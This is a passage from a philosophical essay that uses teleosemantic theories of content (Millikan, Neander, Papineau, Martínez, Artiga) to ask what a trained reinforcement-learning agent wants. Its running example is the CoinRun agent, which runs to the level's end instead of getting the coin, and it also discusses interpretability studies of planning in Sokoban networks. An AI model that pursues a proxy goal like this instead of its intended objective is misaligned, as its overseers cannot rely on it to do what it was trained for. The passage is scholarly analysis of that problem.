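All this assumes that training is a kind of selection. Gradient descent, the method used to train most neural networks, reduces a measure of error step by step, as the coin agent's training increased reward. But natural selection works on many variants that arise by random mutation, some of which leave more copies than others, whereas gradient descent adjusts a single set of weights in a direction calculated before each step.

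Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, address the part of this objection about randomness. They compare weight settings that reduce a language model's errors to traits that increase fitness, and argue that it doesn't matter to teleosemantics whether the changes are random. They say both processes create a clear sense of a goal and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. They are right about randomness, because Millikan's definition requires only that a thing exist because of what earlier things like it did. But their argument doesn't explain how selection can happen with only one network.

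There are several ways to fill the gap. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats the random starting weights as the variation and gradient descent as the process that amplifies useful patterns in them. Garson, in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function*, argues that a trait can get a function because it lasted longer than its rivals, even if nothing reproduced. But Garson requires a population, and it isn't obvious that the weights of one network are rivals in the relevant sense. Cao uses a broader analogy, in which gradient descent takes the place of differential reproduction or retention.

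A simpler reply for the coin agent is that, although it was alone, its behaviour varied and some of that behaviour persisted because of its results. During training it chose its actions partly at random, and training strengthened the tendencies that had led to reward. This closely resembles operant conditioning, the process by which a pigeon learns to press a bar for food. Garson and Papineau's *Teleosemantics, Selection and Novel Contents* discusses conditioning as a selection process that can give rise to new contents. *Machine learning, functions and goals* likewise distinguishes reinforcement learning from supervised learning, in which a system learns from correct answers, on the ground that only reinforcement learning is sensitive to the instrumental value of outputs.

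A language model that learns to predict text doesn't try out actions in this way. The training algorithm calculates that a change to the weights would reduce the error before making the change, so a feature doesn't first appear because of anything it has done. But training takes many steps, and each adjustment depends on how the existing features affect the model's predictions. So a feature that has lasted through thousands of steps is there partly because of its effects. The case for saying that a feature has a function is weaker if it appeared just before training ended.

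Even if training is selection, it may only pass on the functions of whatever set up the learning process, rather than create new ones. Drug use is a test case for the same question about animals. As Roloff describes it, behaviour that brings a biological reward normally triggers the release of dopamine, which strengthens the brain connections that produced it. Alcohol and nicotine trigger the release without any such reward. Garson and Papineau hold that the strengthened connections acquire the function of getting the drug, and that they don't inherit this function from the normal operation of the conditioning system. Roloff replies that the system is still working in an approximately Normal way, so it can pass on functions to these connections too, though it is less clear which ones.

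An agent trained on a badly written reward is in a similar position to the drug user. Its states are for whatever earned the reward if training creates their functions, but for what the designers wanted if those functions are inherited from the designers' purposes.

### Desires without a history

If functions depend on history, a perfect duplicate with no history has no functions. Donald Davidson's example is Swampman, a molecule-for-molecule copy of a living person that forms by chance in a swamp. According to Millikan's theory, Swampman would not want tea, even though he would ask for it and drink it.

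Millikan accepts this consequence. An accidental double's heart would not have the function of pumping blood, and no part of the double could be defective, because there would be nothing it was supposed to do. She compares the double to fool's gold, which people can mistake for gold even when they know what "gold" means. Her definition is meant to identify what purposes really are, as chemists identified what water is, and not to fit every case people would call purposive. She also argues that, in the real world, nothing so complicated and well organised exists without the right history.

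In *The Status of Teleosemantics, or How to Stop Worrying about Swampman*, Papineau recalls that he used to give a similar answer, until a graduate student, Eilert Sundt-Ohlsen, asked him whether it would be all right to kill and eat Swamppeople. Papineau thought it would clearly be wrong. He tried replying that Swamppeople might still be conscious, but most people think it acceptable to kill conscious animals such as cows. Killing people is worse because they have plans and projects, which require desires.

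Papineau's new reply is that merely possible cases are irrelevant. We recognise desires by their role in a person's life, and teleosemantics claims that states with a history of selection fill this role in the actual world. Something else might fill it in a world with Swamppeople. Similarly, a traveller dying of thirst would drink a liquid just like water but with a different chemical structure, and this is no evidence against the theory that water is H₂O. Papineau can even allow that Swamppeople would have desires, but he concedes that actual Swamppeople would threaten the theory and that plenty of them would refute it. Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that Papineau's kind of reply fails because a version of the objection doesn't need a fictitious creature.

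Computers make accidental duplicates less fanciful, because a program could fill a network with random numbers that happened to match a trained network's weights. A copy of the trained network's file doesn't raise the same problem, since it inherits the network's history. A toy network with ten weights, each either on or off, has only 1,024 possible settings, so the program would hit on any given one about once in a thousand tries. With a thousand such weights, it would need about 10³⁰¹ tries on average. Accidental duplicates are therefore easy to make only for networks so simple that few people would credit them with desires, and Papineau can treat a few odd cases as exceptions. If engineers generated many random networks and kept the one that scored best, its success would explain why they kept it, although Roloff holds that direct functions require several rounds of selection.

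An accidental twin of the coin agent would run past the coin on exactly the same levels as the original, despite its different history. Papineau argues that history can still help us predict what a thing will do, because we rarely know all of its causal powers. For example, someone who learns that a spinning wheel was originally a bicycle can make sense of its quirks. Similarly, engineers can read every weight in a network and still not know how it will behave on a new level, so its training is useful evidence even if it doesn't settle what the agent wants.

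## Representations that describe and direct at once

If we ask what the coin agent wanted, we assume that it had a desire separate from its reading of the screen. Many simple creatures may have no such separate desires. Millikan thinks that some signals and inner states describe the world and direct behaviour at the same time. She calls them pushmi-pullyu representations, after the Doctor Dolittle animal with a head at each end.

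### The hen's food call

When a hen finds food, she makes a call that brings her chicks to her. Suppose this is the only effect on chicks for which selection preserved the call. Its function is then to bring the chicks to the food and so feed them, which makes it directive, with content like "come here now and eat!" But coming to the hen feeds the chicks only if there is food where she is. The call is therefore also descriptive, with content like "here's food now". If a hen calls by mistake over a patch of gravel, the description is false, and the chicks come but can't eat, so they carry out only half of the directive.

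Millikan finds it more reasonable to suppose that the hen's call acts directly on the chick's behaviour than to explain the response with a belief and a desire. On the belief-desire explanation, the chick would hear the call, form the belief that there is food over there, retrieve its desire to eat, and infer that it should go. If the call acts directly, the chick goes where the hen finds food, and there is no step at which it could reach a different conclusion.

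This is why she considers such states more primitive than beliefs and desires, rather than a belief and a desire joined together. Information about the world and goals are useful to an animal only if it can combine them. So an animal with purely descriptive or purely directive states must already be capable of practical inference, which means working out what to do from what it wants and believes. The chick doesn't need this ability. If a chick that was too full to eat could hear the call, stay where it was and visit the spot an hour later, it would be using the descriptive half on its own, and we would have some reason to credit it with a belief.

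An animal can have an inner map without having beliefs. There is evidence that a honeybee watching a dance marks the nectar's location on a map in its head. If the bee only ever uses the mark to fly there, Millikan counts the mark as a pushmi-pullyu representation, not a belief.

She suspects that human intentions also belong in this category. Someone who intends to visit her mother on Sunday needs a state that gets her there, and needs to take the visit into account when a friend suggests tennis. Storing the plan twice in the brain would be wasteful, so the same state may serve both purposes. Unlike the hen's call, an intention describes and directs the same thing.

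### Artiga's argument that every representation is like this

Artiga, in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, argues that standard teleosemantics makes every representation a pushmi-pullyu one, including beliefs and desires. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A representation stands between a producer and a consumer.
2. The producer has the function of helping the consumer by making the representation when some condition S holds.
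3. The consumer has the function of bringing about some effect E, and the explanation of how it has done so mentions S.
4. By the rule for descriptive content, the representation describes S.
5. By the rule for directive content, it directs the consumer to bring about E.

The first three steps only spell out what a representation is, so nothing could be a representation without having both descriptive and directive content. This is awkward for Millikan, who thinks people also have pure beliefs and pure desires. It also undermines what Artiga sees as the main motivation for Millikan's proposal, which was to help explain how purely directive states arose, because no such states could exist.

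An obvious reply is that beliefs don't prompt any particular action. Believing that there is an umbrella in the closet might lead someone to fetch it, to conclude that Susan has returned it, or to do nothing. Artiga answers with beavers, which slap the water with their tails when danger approaches. Suppose some beavers responded by hiding, some by running away and others by guarding the burrow. The slap would still mean danger, because all these responses helped only when a predator was around. But this explanation assumes a definite set of responses that mattered to selection. The slap's function is then to produce some response from that set, which gives it directive content, though broad.

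Artiga is probably right that there is always such a set, but a very broad set probably does not amount to a directive. Millikan compared directives to blueprints, and a blueprint with the instruction "build whatever suits your purposes" would not help a builder. The same rules also give an odd result for desires. Acting on a desire for tea succeeds only if tea is available, so the desire would also describe the world as containing tea, and wanting something unavailable would be a kind of false belief. This seems to show that the rules are too loose, not that desires are partly descriptions.

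A better way to draw the line is to ask whether a state determines the response by itself or only together with another state that can vary independently. Artiga requires any dividing line to be objective and to explain a difference in content, and this one arguably meets both requirements. But it isn't sharp. He mentions a rat that presses a lever when a light goes on, but only if it is hungry. The rat's response depends on its hunger as well, yet its representation of the light still seems to be a pushmi-pullyu one.

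One can also accept Artiga's argument but deny that it counts against pushmi-pullyu states. We need these states to explain how simple creatures adapt their behaviour to their surroundings without inference, and this reason for positing them doesn't depend on Millikan's theory of content. If her definitions can't distinguish them from beliefs and desires, we should change the definitions. This seems right, since whether a chick draws an inference depends on the mechanism inside it. But it leaves us without an agreed rule for determining what such a state describes and what it directs.

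### What a separate goal requires

We can ask the same question about the mechanism inside the coin agent. The simplest kind of agent maps scenes straight to moves:

move = f(scene)

The weights determine the function f, and no state of the agent needs to stand for an outcome. An agent with a separate goal uses two inputs:

move = the option whose predicted result, given the scene, best satisfies the goal

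This agent needs a state that represents the goal and can change while its representation of the scene stays the same. It also needs a way to predict the results of its actions, and a process that uses both the goal and the predictions to choose a move. The two kinds of agent could make the same moves on every training level, so we can't tell from success in training which kind we have.

Representing goals separately from situations is most useful when goals vary. An animal with 10 goals that meets 100 kinds of situation would need 1,000 responses if it had one for every combination. If it represented goals and situations separately, it would need only 110 states, plus the machinery to combine them. The coin agent had the same reward throughout training, so it had no such reason to represent its goal separately.

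Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, regard this ability to combine as central to goals. Suppose someone wants to run the Boston marathon without getting injured. When she learns that regular stretching helps prevent injuries, her goal combines with this knowledge and she adds stretching to her routine, although nobody has ever rewarded her for it.

Combining old behaviours doesn't achieve the same thing as combining goals. In their example, a rat knows the best route to a big cheese via a small blue one, and the best route via a small pink one. If it averaged the two routes, it might walk straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals and then work out a new route.

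Abel and Ho also suggest that the content of a goal is a ranking of the policies an agent could follow, so two goals have the same content if they rank all policies the same way. Unlike Millikan's theory, this account doesn't use history, but the coin agent is still a problem for it, because seeking the coin and seeking the right-hand end rank every policy the same way on the training levels.

### Devaluation tests

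Psychologists test whether an animal's behaviour depends on a goal by training it to do something for a reward, making the reward less attractive, and seeing whether the animal still does it. According to *Place vs. Response Learning*, researchers began using this test in the 1980s, and perhaps the most common way to make a food reward less attractive is to pair it with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes the animal ill. Researchers consider the behaviour goal-directed if the animal later stops working for the food, and a habit if it continues.

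*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* reports a gentler version. Mice learned to press a lever for one flavour of a nutrition drink. They then had 45 minutes to drink that flavour before one test and a different flavour before another. Pressing earned nothing in either test, so the mice had to rely on what they already knew. Mice with limited training pressed significantly less after drinking the flavour they had worked for. They drank similar amounts both times, so fullness alone doesn't explain the difference.

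Animals respond to devaluation after moderate training but not after overtraining. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* credits this result to Adams and says later studies replicated it. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* explains the difference by saying that animals represent the goal in memory when they perform goal-directed actions, but perform habits more automatically and without representing the goal.

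These results support Millikan's distinction between having a purpose and representing it. Reward explains why a rat presses the lever both early and late in training, so on her theory the purpose of the pressing is to get food in both periods. But the rat seems to have a separate state that represents the food as its goal only in the early period.

If an animal stops working for a food after the food has been devalued, that is better evidence of a goal than continuing to work would be of a habit. An animal that continues may still like the food enough to work for it. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) warn in *The evaluation of devaluation* that researchers wrongly classify goal-directed actions as habits when the devaluation is too weak.

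Abel and Ho describe a version of the test where the experimenter moves the water in a maze. If the rat stops going to the old location after minimal training, that counts as evidence that it has a goal. In the coin experiment, which was fairly similar, the agent kept running to the right. By this measure it seems to have acted from habit, though an agent with a separate goal of moving right would also have done this. Only changing how much the agent valued moving right could distinguish the two explanations.

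It isn't obvious how to do that to an agent that never gets hungry or ill. In one respect, though, the test should be easier to run on a machine. Schulz and Scheuber (2026) point out in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* that researchers can copy a trained machine exactly and compare it with a copy that hasn't had the same experience. So we could teach one copy of the coin agent that coins now reduce its reward, teach another the same about the right-hand end, and leave a third alone. But further training changes an agent's responses directly, so if the first copy began to avoid coins, it might have updated a goal or only acquired a new response to the sight of a coin. If we froze the weights, an agent without memory couldn't learn from its experience.

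### Plans inside trained networks

Looking inside the network may be more informative. Nobody built a planner into the coin agent, but training can produce one. The clearest evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a DRC agent, which processes each observation several times before it moves but has no built-in model of the game. They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does.

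To look for plans, the researchers trained simple classifiers to predict from the network's activity whether the agent would later push a box off a given square, and in which direction. The classifiers did far better with this activity than with the raw observation, and the predicted pushes usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The agent also seemed to evaluate these routes, since it sometimes replaced an obvious but impossible route with a longer one. When the researchers made it wait five steps before acting, its plans became more accurate.

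They then tested whether the plans affected behaviour. In levels with a short and a long route, they edited the network's activity to make it plan the long route. The agent walked the long route in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer they edited, compared with about 30% for random edits. Edits to make it push a box along the long route worked in 56% to 81% of attempts, again much more often than random edits.

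Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how a similar network makes its plans. Certain channels hold the planned moves. In one of them, high activity at a square means the agent will push a box to the right once the box gets there. The network extends these routes step by step, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along a route and can erase it. When the researchers erased the stored activity in the 59 channels that hold routes, the solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels they tested.

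Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network pursues a goal by internal reasoning and has learned its own value function, which differs slightly from its training reward. Each step in training reduced the reward by 0.1, but the planned routes don't record their length. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route tends to connect a box to a target first, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer one.

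This is good evidence of planning, but it doesn't show that the network has a separate desire. Some channels mainly represent where the targets are, so information about the level is partly separate from the plan. The channels that hold the plan are like intentions as Millikan describes them, since the same activity predicts where a box will go and causes the agent to push it there. But the network seems to push boxes onto targets because of its weights, which start routes at every target. If targets became harmful, the network would presumably keep pushing boxes onto them until someone retrained it.

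The table shows what this would mean for three agents that had all learned to get coins.

| How the agent works | If the coin is in a new place | If coins become harmful |
|---|---|---|
| It maps scenes straight to moves | It may or may not reach the coin, depending on which features of the scene trigger its moves | It carries on until someone retrains it |
| It plans, with its goal fixed in the weights | It plans a route to the coin | It carries on until someone retrains it |
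| It plans, with its goal in a separate state | It plans a route to the coin | It can stop once it learns of the harm |

The Sokoban results may not tell us much about the coin agent. Players who don't think ahead do badly at Sokoban, whereas running right was nearly always a good idea in the coin game. The type of network may also matter. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that most of its results did not hold for a ResNet, which lacks the repeated processing. Bush and colleagues, however, report some evidence of planning in a ResNet. They also say it is still an open question whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

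### When the question has only a joint answer

The maze-running mouse resembles the coin agent more closely, and its cheese-tracking channels look rather like pushmi-pullyu representations. Mini and colleagues replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. This changed the mouse's most likely move at the decision point in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

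The researchers call the channels goal representations, but the result fits a change of belief just as well, since the mouse often acted as if the cheese were somewhere else. If we played a recording of a hen's food call from the far side of the yard, the chicks would run there, and it would be pointless to argue about whether we had changed their beliefs or their desires. Similarly, there may be no fact about whether the edit changed the mouse's beliefs or its desires.

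The straight-line distance to the cheese affected whether the mouse went for it, even after Mini and colleagues controlled for the number of steps it would have to take. If the mouse had a standing desire for cheese, the length of the walk should affect its choice. It behaved more as if seeing cheese nearby triggered the pursuit, though the researchers think the network has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they didn't find.

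If the coin agent is like this, we can't say what it wanted without also saying what it took to be true. The state that made it run may have meant both "the coin is to the right" and "go right and get it". In that case, when the researchers moved the coin, the description became false and the agent carried out only part of the directive. Or perhaps the state meant "the way right is open" and "keep going right", and nothing went wrong. We can't combine the description from one pair with the directive from the other, because on Millikan's theory the description is whatever must be true for the response to do its job. This ties description and directive more closely than theories that assign beliefs and desires jointly tie those, since such theories still give the agent two states.

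It also affects one of the two original explanations of the agent's behaviour, that the agent wanted the coin but failed to recognise it. That explanation requires a desire for the coin that persists when recognition fails. An agent that maps scenes directly to moves has no such desire, so it can't have run past something it wanted, even if training gave its running the purpose of getting the coin.

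## What the state detects or what its user needs: two rules for content

If a single state in the coin agent both described the level and directed the agent's running, it might have represented either the coin or the far end of the level, where the coin always lay. Philosophers have debated a similar choice for decades, using the example of a frog that snaps at flies. Some hold that a state represents what it detects, and others that it represents whatever has to be there for the response to be useful.

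### The frog's chain

When something small and dark moves through a frog's field of view, cells in its visual system fire and the frog shoots out its tongue. In the wild the thing is often a fly, which the frog eats. But a pellet from a BB gun can set off the same cells. If their firing means "food there", the frog has made a mistake about the pellet. If it means "small dark moving thing there", the frog was right, even though the pellet wasn't food.

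The function of the cells doesn't settle this, because they have a chain of functions, each performed in order to perform the next. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, takes the point from Karen Neander. The frog tracks small dark moving things in order to track flies, and it tracks flies in order to track food. Each of these helped earlier frogs survive, so each is part of why frogs still have the cells. Contents are low if they lie near the start of the chain, close to the features that trigger the state, and high if they lie near its end, close to the features that make the response worthwhile.

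Earlier frogs also needed oxygen and gravity to catch flies, but nobody thinks the cells represent either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several interpreters of Millikan exclude such conditions by counting only those specific to the state. Frogs need oxygen whether or not the cells are firing, whereas they need a fly at a certain spot only when the cells send the tongue there.

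### What the user needs

Millikan starts with the consumer, which here is the mechanism that flicks the tongue. Its job is to feed the frog, and it did that job when there was food where the tongue went. The food was also small and dark, but that made no difference to its value as a meal. So on her view, the firing means "frog food there".

Under this rule, what a state represents depends on why the state was worth having, and the state doesn't have to be reliable. In *Teleosemantics*, Papineau supposes that vervet monkeys are so cautious that clouds and aeroplanes set off most of their eagle calls. Monkeys that hear the call look up, which helps them only if there is an eagle, so the call means "eagle" even though most calls are false. The rule also allows animals to represent things they can't sense. Millikan asks how else a tortoise could think that there was food in some direction, since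 nobody can see that a plant is nutritious.

The problem is that a response usually succeeds only if many conditions are met. A male hoverfly darts after anything that casts a shadow of the right shape and speed on his retina, and sometimes he catches a female and mates. Neander asks what was present on all and only the occasions when such a chase led to descendants. The target had to be a fertile female who lived long enough to lay eggs, and the eggs had to hatch into fertile offspring. If the male's detector represents all of this, he misrepresents a female whenever she is infertile or a bat is about to eat her, which few people would accept.

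Millikan replies that a representation has a producer as well as a consumer. The producer can't have the function of making states that match a condition unless it is sensitive to signs of that condition, and the male's eyes pick up no signs of fertility. Martínez objects, in *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, that whether they do depends on which hoverflies we consider. Suppose that half of all hoverflies are female, that 80% of females are fertile, and that 90% of the hoverflies that set off the male's detector are female. Among females, the chance of being fertile is 80% whether or not they set off the detector. But 40% of all hoverflies are fertile females, compared with 72% of those that set off the detector. Millikan considers all hoverflies when she argues that the detector carries information about females, but only females when she argues that it carries none about fertility.

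Martínez sees no principled reason for the switch. One could defend it by saying that the detector distinguishes females from males but not fertile females from infertile ones. But that defense makes the content depend in large part on what the producer can distinguish, which brings Millikan close to Neander's own view.

Papineau tries to stop the chain at the consumer's specific function, the most immediate effect that a part is supposed to have, at the level of analysis where we treat the part as a single unit. The heart pumps blood in order to circulate oxygen in order to keep the animal alive. But if oxygen isn't circulating, the problem may be in the lungs, so only pumping is specific to the heart. Similarly, the frog's tongue mechanism has done its job once it catches an insect, whatever the stomach then does with it. On this view, the firing means "flying insect there".

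This rules out survival and reproduction as the specific function, but Bergman asks why that function is to catch flying insects and not to catch non-poisonous ones. The frog has no other system for keeping out poisonous insects, so we can't blame the failure on another system, as we blamed the lungs instead of the heart. Papineau's test seems to work only where different systems in the animal do different jobs.

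### What the state detects

On Neander's theory, which covers only sensory and perceptual states, a state represents whatever its producer has the function of responding to by making that state. She argues that a system can have the function of responding to one thing by doing another, as some animals have a system for producing melatonin when the light dims. The frog's visual system responds to size, darkness and movement but not to nutritional value, and selection can't have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had. The firing therefore means "small dark moving thing there". It would mean this even if every such thing in the frog's surroundings were a fly, as Jerry Fodor imagines.

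Neander points out that a frog that snaps at a pellet isn't malfunctioning. Its visual system is doing what it was selected to do, so it seems strange to say that the frog has made an error. People do make mistakes when all their faculties are working properly, but Neander attributes this to learning and inference, and the frog's response is presumably hard-wired.

Neander also argues from the science of vision, using toads as her example. Mendelovici and Bourget, in *Karen Neander's A Mark of the Mental*, explain that in her view a visual system has to extract what it represents from the retina by further processing. A scientist who wants to know how a toad picks out prey has to find out which visible features its cells respond to, and learning that the prey is nutritious doesn't help. The argument is a good one about the states that such scientists study, but Mendelovici and Bourget doubt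 that it carries over to the everyday kind of representation that Neander set out to explain.

Her theory still allows for error. A frog with certain kinds of brain damage will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own legs, and its cells then fire at something they aren't supposed to respond to.

But the frog responds to dark moving things by responding to light on its retina, so Neander needs another principle to explain why the firing doesn't represent the light. Her principle is that if a system has the function of responding to X by responding to Y, and not the other way round, its state represents X. Taken alone, this would imply that the firing represents flies, because the frog also responds to flies by responding to small dark things. Neander therefore applies the principle only to candidates that have already passed her sensitivity test, which rules out flies.

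Martínez, in a review of *A Mark of the Mental*, doubts that she can have it both ways. Flies fail the test because the frog can't tell them from other small dark things. But presumably it also couldn't tell a small dark thing from a good enough film of one, so by the same standard small dark things should fail too. Martínez supports his objection with a theorem from information theory, the data-processing inequality. If an influence passes along a single chain from the insect to the light and from the light to the cell, then

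I(cell; light) ≥ I(cell; insect)

where I measures how much information one thing carries about another. The cell can never carry more information about the insect than about the light. If we ask only what the cell discriminates best, the content shrinks towards patterns on the retina.

Dretske found the same problem in bacteria whose tiny internal magnets guide them down to oxygen-free mud. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria may swim up and die. We could say either that their magnets misrepresented where the mud is or that they correctly represented the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske suggested that an animal represents the distant thing if it can learn any number of new ways of detecting it, because there is then no fixed list of cues that the state could represent instead. Critics dispute whether this works. The test would be awkward to apply to a trained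 network, which can learn new cues during training but typically not after its weights are frozen.

### Animals that climb towards red

Paul Pietroski invented a case to show that the appeal to the user gives the wrong result. The kimu are colour-blind animals. A mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that red triggers. These mutants enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the rising sun or some red flowers. Predators called snorf hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads only because the climbers escape them.

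On Millikan's theory, B means something like "fewer snorf this way", although a kimu may never have seen a snorf and might not recognise one. Pietroski thinks the kimu obviously see red and want to see red. He says they would eagerly join a crowd of snorf if someone planted a red flag in it. B also represents red on Neander's theory.

Millikan accepts the consequence. Carolyn Price defends her, arguing that a desire to avoid snorf is a better reason for climbing a hill than a desire to see something red. *The Plausibility of Teleological Content Ascriptions* (Rountree 1997) argues that the example fails because the kimu are too simple, comparable to real organisms about which we have no such intuitions. It adds that a more sophisticated version would be unlikely to evolve.

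The flag case distinguishes the two rules but doesn't refute Millikan, who can say that the kimu walk into the crowd because B falsely represents it as free of snorf. Price's argument isn't decisive either, since wanting to see red seems a good reason to go where red things are. But for predicting where the kimu will go next, knowing what triggers B is more useful than knowing why B spread.

### Shea's information requirement

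Nicholas Shea thinks that consumer-based theories fail to capture how true beliefs explain success. We often give such explanations, as when we say that John got a beer because he rightly believed there was one in the fridge. If a belief's truth condition is just the condition under which acting on it succeeds, this explanation is nearly empty, like saying that a pill sends people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

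Shea therefore requires a state R to carry information about the condition C that it represents:

chance(C, given R) > chance(C, given no R)

The inequality must hold for a common natural reason within some region, and it must help explain why the system exists. In *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity*, Artiga replies that standard teleosemantics can answer the charge of circularity by itself, and that if it couldn't, Shea's version would probably be circular too.

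Whoever is right, the requirement does little to narrow the choice between low and high contents. Suppose that a fly is present 90% of the time when the frog's cells fire and 1% of the time when they don't. The cells then carry information about flies. Since most flies are edible and all of them are dark moving things, the cells almost certainly carry information about food and dark moving things too.

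### Two measures of the same record

According to Bergman, Martínez has shown that choosing between low and high content amounts to choosing whether to maximise the chance that the state is correct when it occurs or the benefit to the animal when it is correct.

Suppose that a frog's cells fire 1,000 times, always in response to a dark moving thing. In 900 cases the thing is a fly, and 850 of those flies are edible. Suppose also that each edible fly is worth one unit and everything else is worth nothing.

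| What a firing means | Correct firings | Chance that a firing is correct | Average payoff of a correct firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark moving thing | 1,000 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Fly | 900 | 0.9 | 0.94 |
| Edible fly | 850 | 0.85 | 1 |

"Dark moving thing" has the highest chance of being correct, and "edible fly" has the highest payoff. Multiplying the two measures gives 0.85 in every row, because the frog gets 850 meals from 1,000 firings however we describe them. Martínez derives the same kind of result for an imaginary creature that grabs orange round things, most of which are peaches. He also counts the occasions when its detector stays off. Selection depends on the total benefit, which is the same under each description, so we can't use it to decide which description gives the content.

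Neither measure gives a stopping point, so the retina and the hoverfly raise two forms of the same problem. A pattern of light on the retina is also present at every firing, so it does at least as well as "dark moving thing" on the chance of being correct. For the payoff measure, suppose that 50 of the edible flies carried a disease and did the frog no good. The payoff for "edible fly" would then fall to 0.94, and "edible fly without the disease" would replace it with a payoff of 1.

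Martínez concludes that the content is a natural kind rather than any one property in the chain. On his account, some mechanism in the environment keeps the detectable properties and the useful ones together, and the content is the kind that this mechanism sustains. For the creature that grabs orange round things, the mechanism is probably the reproduction of peaches, and the content is "peach". Bergman instead accepts that the content of such simple states is indeterminate.

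### The coin and the end wall

Suppose the coin agent's network contains a state that becomes active near the end of a level and prompts the last part of the run. On Neander's rule, the state's content depends on what switches it on. If the tall wall at the end does so whether or not there is a coin, the state means "end wall there". On Millikan's rule, the content depends on the conditions under which acting on the state led to reward. The agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, not the wall, so the state means "coin there". When the agent later arrives at a wall with no coin, the state is accurate on Neander's rule and false on Millikan's.

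Researchers can test what activates a state. The critic's estimates depended on the end of the level and not on the coin, which fits the content "end wall there". But the actor kept running through the permeable wall, so it may have been responding to an open path rather than the wall.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested a standard agent on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels with the coin placed at random. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a simple program that chose at random between three ways of moving right. They think the small advantage could come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall while the coin was visible behind it. The sight of a coin therefore probably had little influence on its moves, though some state inside the network might still have registered the coin.

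The two measures don't help here. Suppose the state occurs 1,000 times in training, always at the end wall, and touching a coin earns a reward of 10. The table compares ordinary training with an imaginary version in which, on 20 of those occasions, the coin was somewhere else and the agent missed it.

| What the state means | Chance correct, coin always at the wall | Payoff when correct | Chance correct, coin elsewhere 20 times | Payoff when correct |
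|---|---|---|---|---|
| End wall there | 1 | 10 | 1 | 9.8 |
| Coin there | 1 | 10 | 0.98 | 10 |

When the coin is always at the wall, the two contents tie on both measures. They also tie on Shea's requirement, since the state raises the chance of a wall and the chance of a coin equally. If the coin is elsewhere a few times, low and high content differ again, with "end wall there" scoring higher on accuracy and "coin there" scoring higher on payoff.

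Neander's and Millikan's rules can still assign a content when the measures tie, because they also depend on causes. Even if the wall and the coin always occur together, the wall can be what switches the state on and the coin can be what produces the reward. Neander's rule then picks the wall and Millikan's picks the coin, so we can't use the causal facts to choose between the rules.

Armstrong and colleagues encountered the same ambiguity with an algorithm they designed. The algorithm used rewarded training levels and unrewarded test levels to produce two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person then had to choose between two pictures to indicate which function was correct. After further training on the chosen function, their agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels.

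Papineau's specific functions don't settle which of the two contents is right either. If the part of the network that chooses moves has the job of touching coins, it fails when it reaches a wall with no coin. If its job is only to bring the character to the end of the level, it succeeds there, and the missing coin is due to the program that generated the level.

### From descriptions to goals

All these rules were made for descriptive representations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the formulation of Millikan's theory used in the frog example covers only these. Neander leaves the contents of beliefs and desires out of her theory. Egan's *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science* describes its scope as "low-level non-conceptual cognition".

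So even if everyone agreed that the coin agent's state meant "end wall there", we wouldn't know what the agent wanted. An agent that wanted to reach the wall could have the same detector as one that wanted coins and used the wall as a sign that a coin was near. The content "coin there" wouldn't show that the agent wanted the coin either, since an agent that avoided coins would also need to detect them.

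We can't simply extend Neander's rule to goals. On her theory, a state represents the kind of thing that is supposed to cause it, but a goal is for an outcome that lies in the future and may never happen. Millikan similarly points out that thoughts about tomorrow are never caused by tomorrow. A rule for goals has to concern what a state is supposed to bring about.

Papineau's version of the consumer theory already allows for this. In *Teleosemantics*, he considers a consumer that responds to a representation R with behaviour B and has the purpose of achieving an end E. R then represents C, the condition that ensures B leads to E. If B is the coin agent's running, C is a coin to the right when E is touching the coin, and an open path when E is reaching the far end.

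We therefore need E before we can work out C. In animals with desires, Papineau treats the desires as consumers with specific functions. The function of a desire for water is to get water into the body, and the desire has performed that function even if the stomach fails to absorb the water. To say the same of the coin agent, we would have to find something in the network whose function is to bring about an outcome, and then explain why that outcome is touching the coin rather than reaching the far end.

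## Papineau and success semantics: fixing desires first, then beliefs

Papineau first settles what desires are for and then works out what beliefs are about. He builds on an idea Frank Ramsey published in 1927. Suppose a chicken refuses to eat a certain kind of caterpillar. Refusing is useful if the caterpillars are poisonous and not otherwise, so Ramsey suggested we might call this behaviour a belief that they are poisonous. In the early 1990s, Jamie Whyte developed the idea into a general theory called success semantics. On this theory, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that actions based on the belief satisfy the desires they serve. *Teleosemantics* gives the example of someone who puts his traps in a certain bay because he wants lobsters. The belief behind his action is that there are lobsters in the bay, because there must be for him to catch any.

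### Why agents act and why they get what they want

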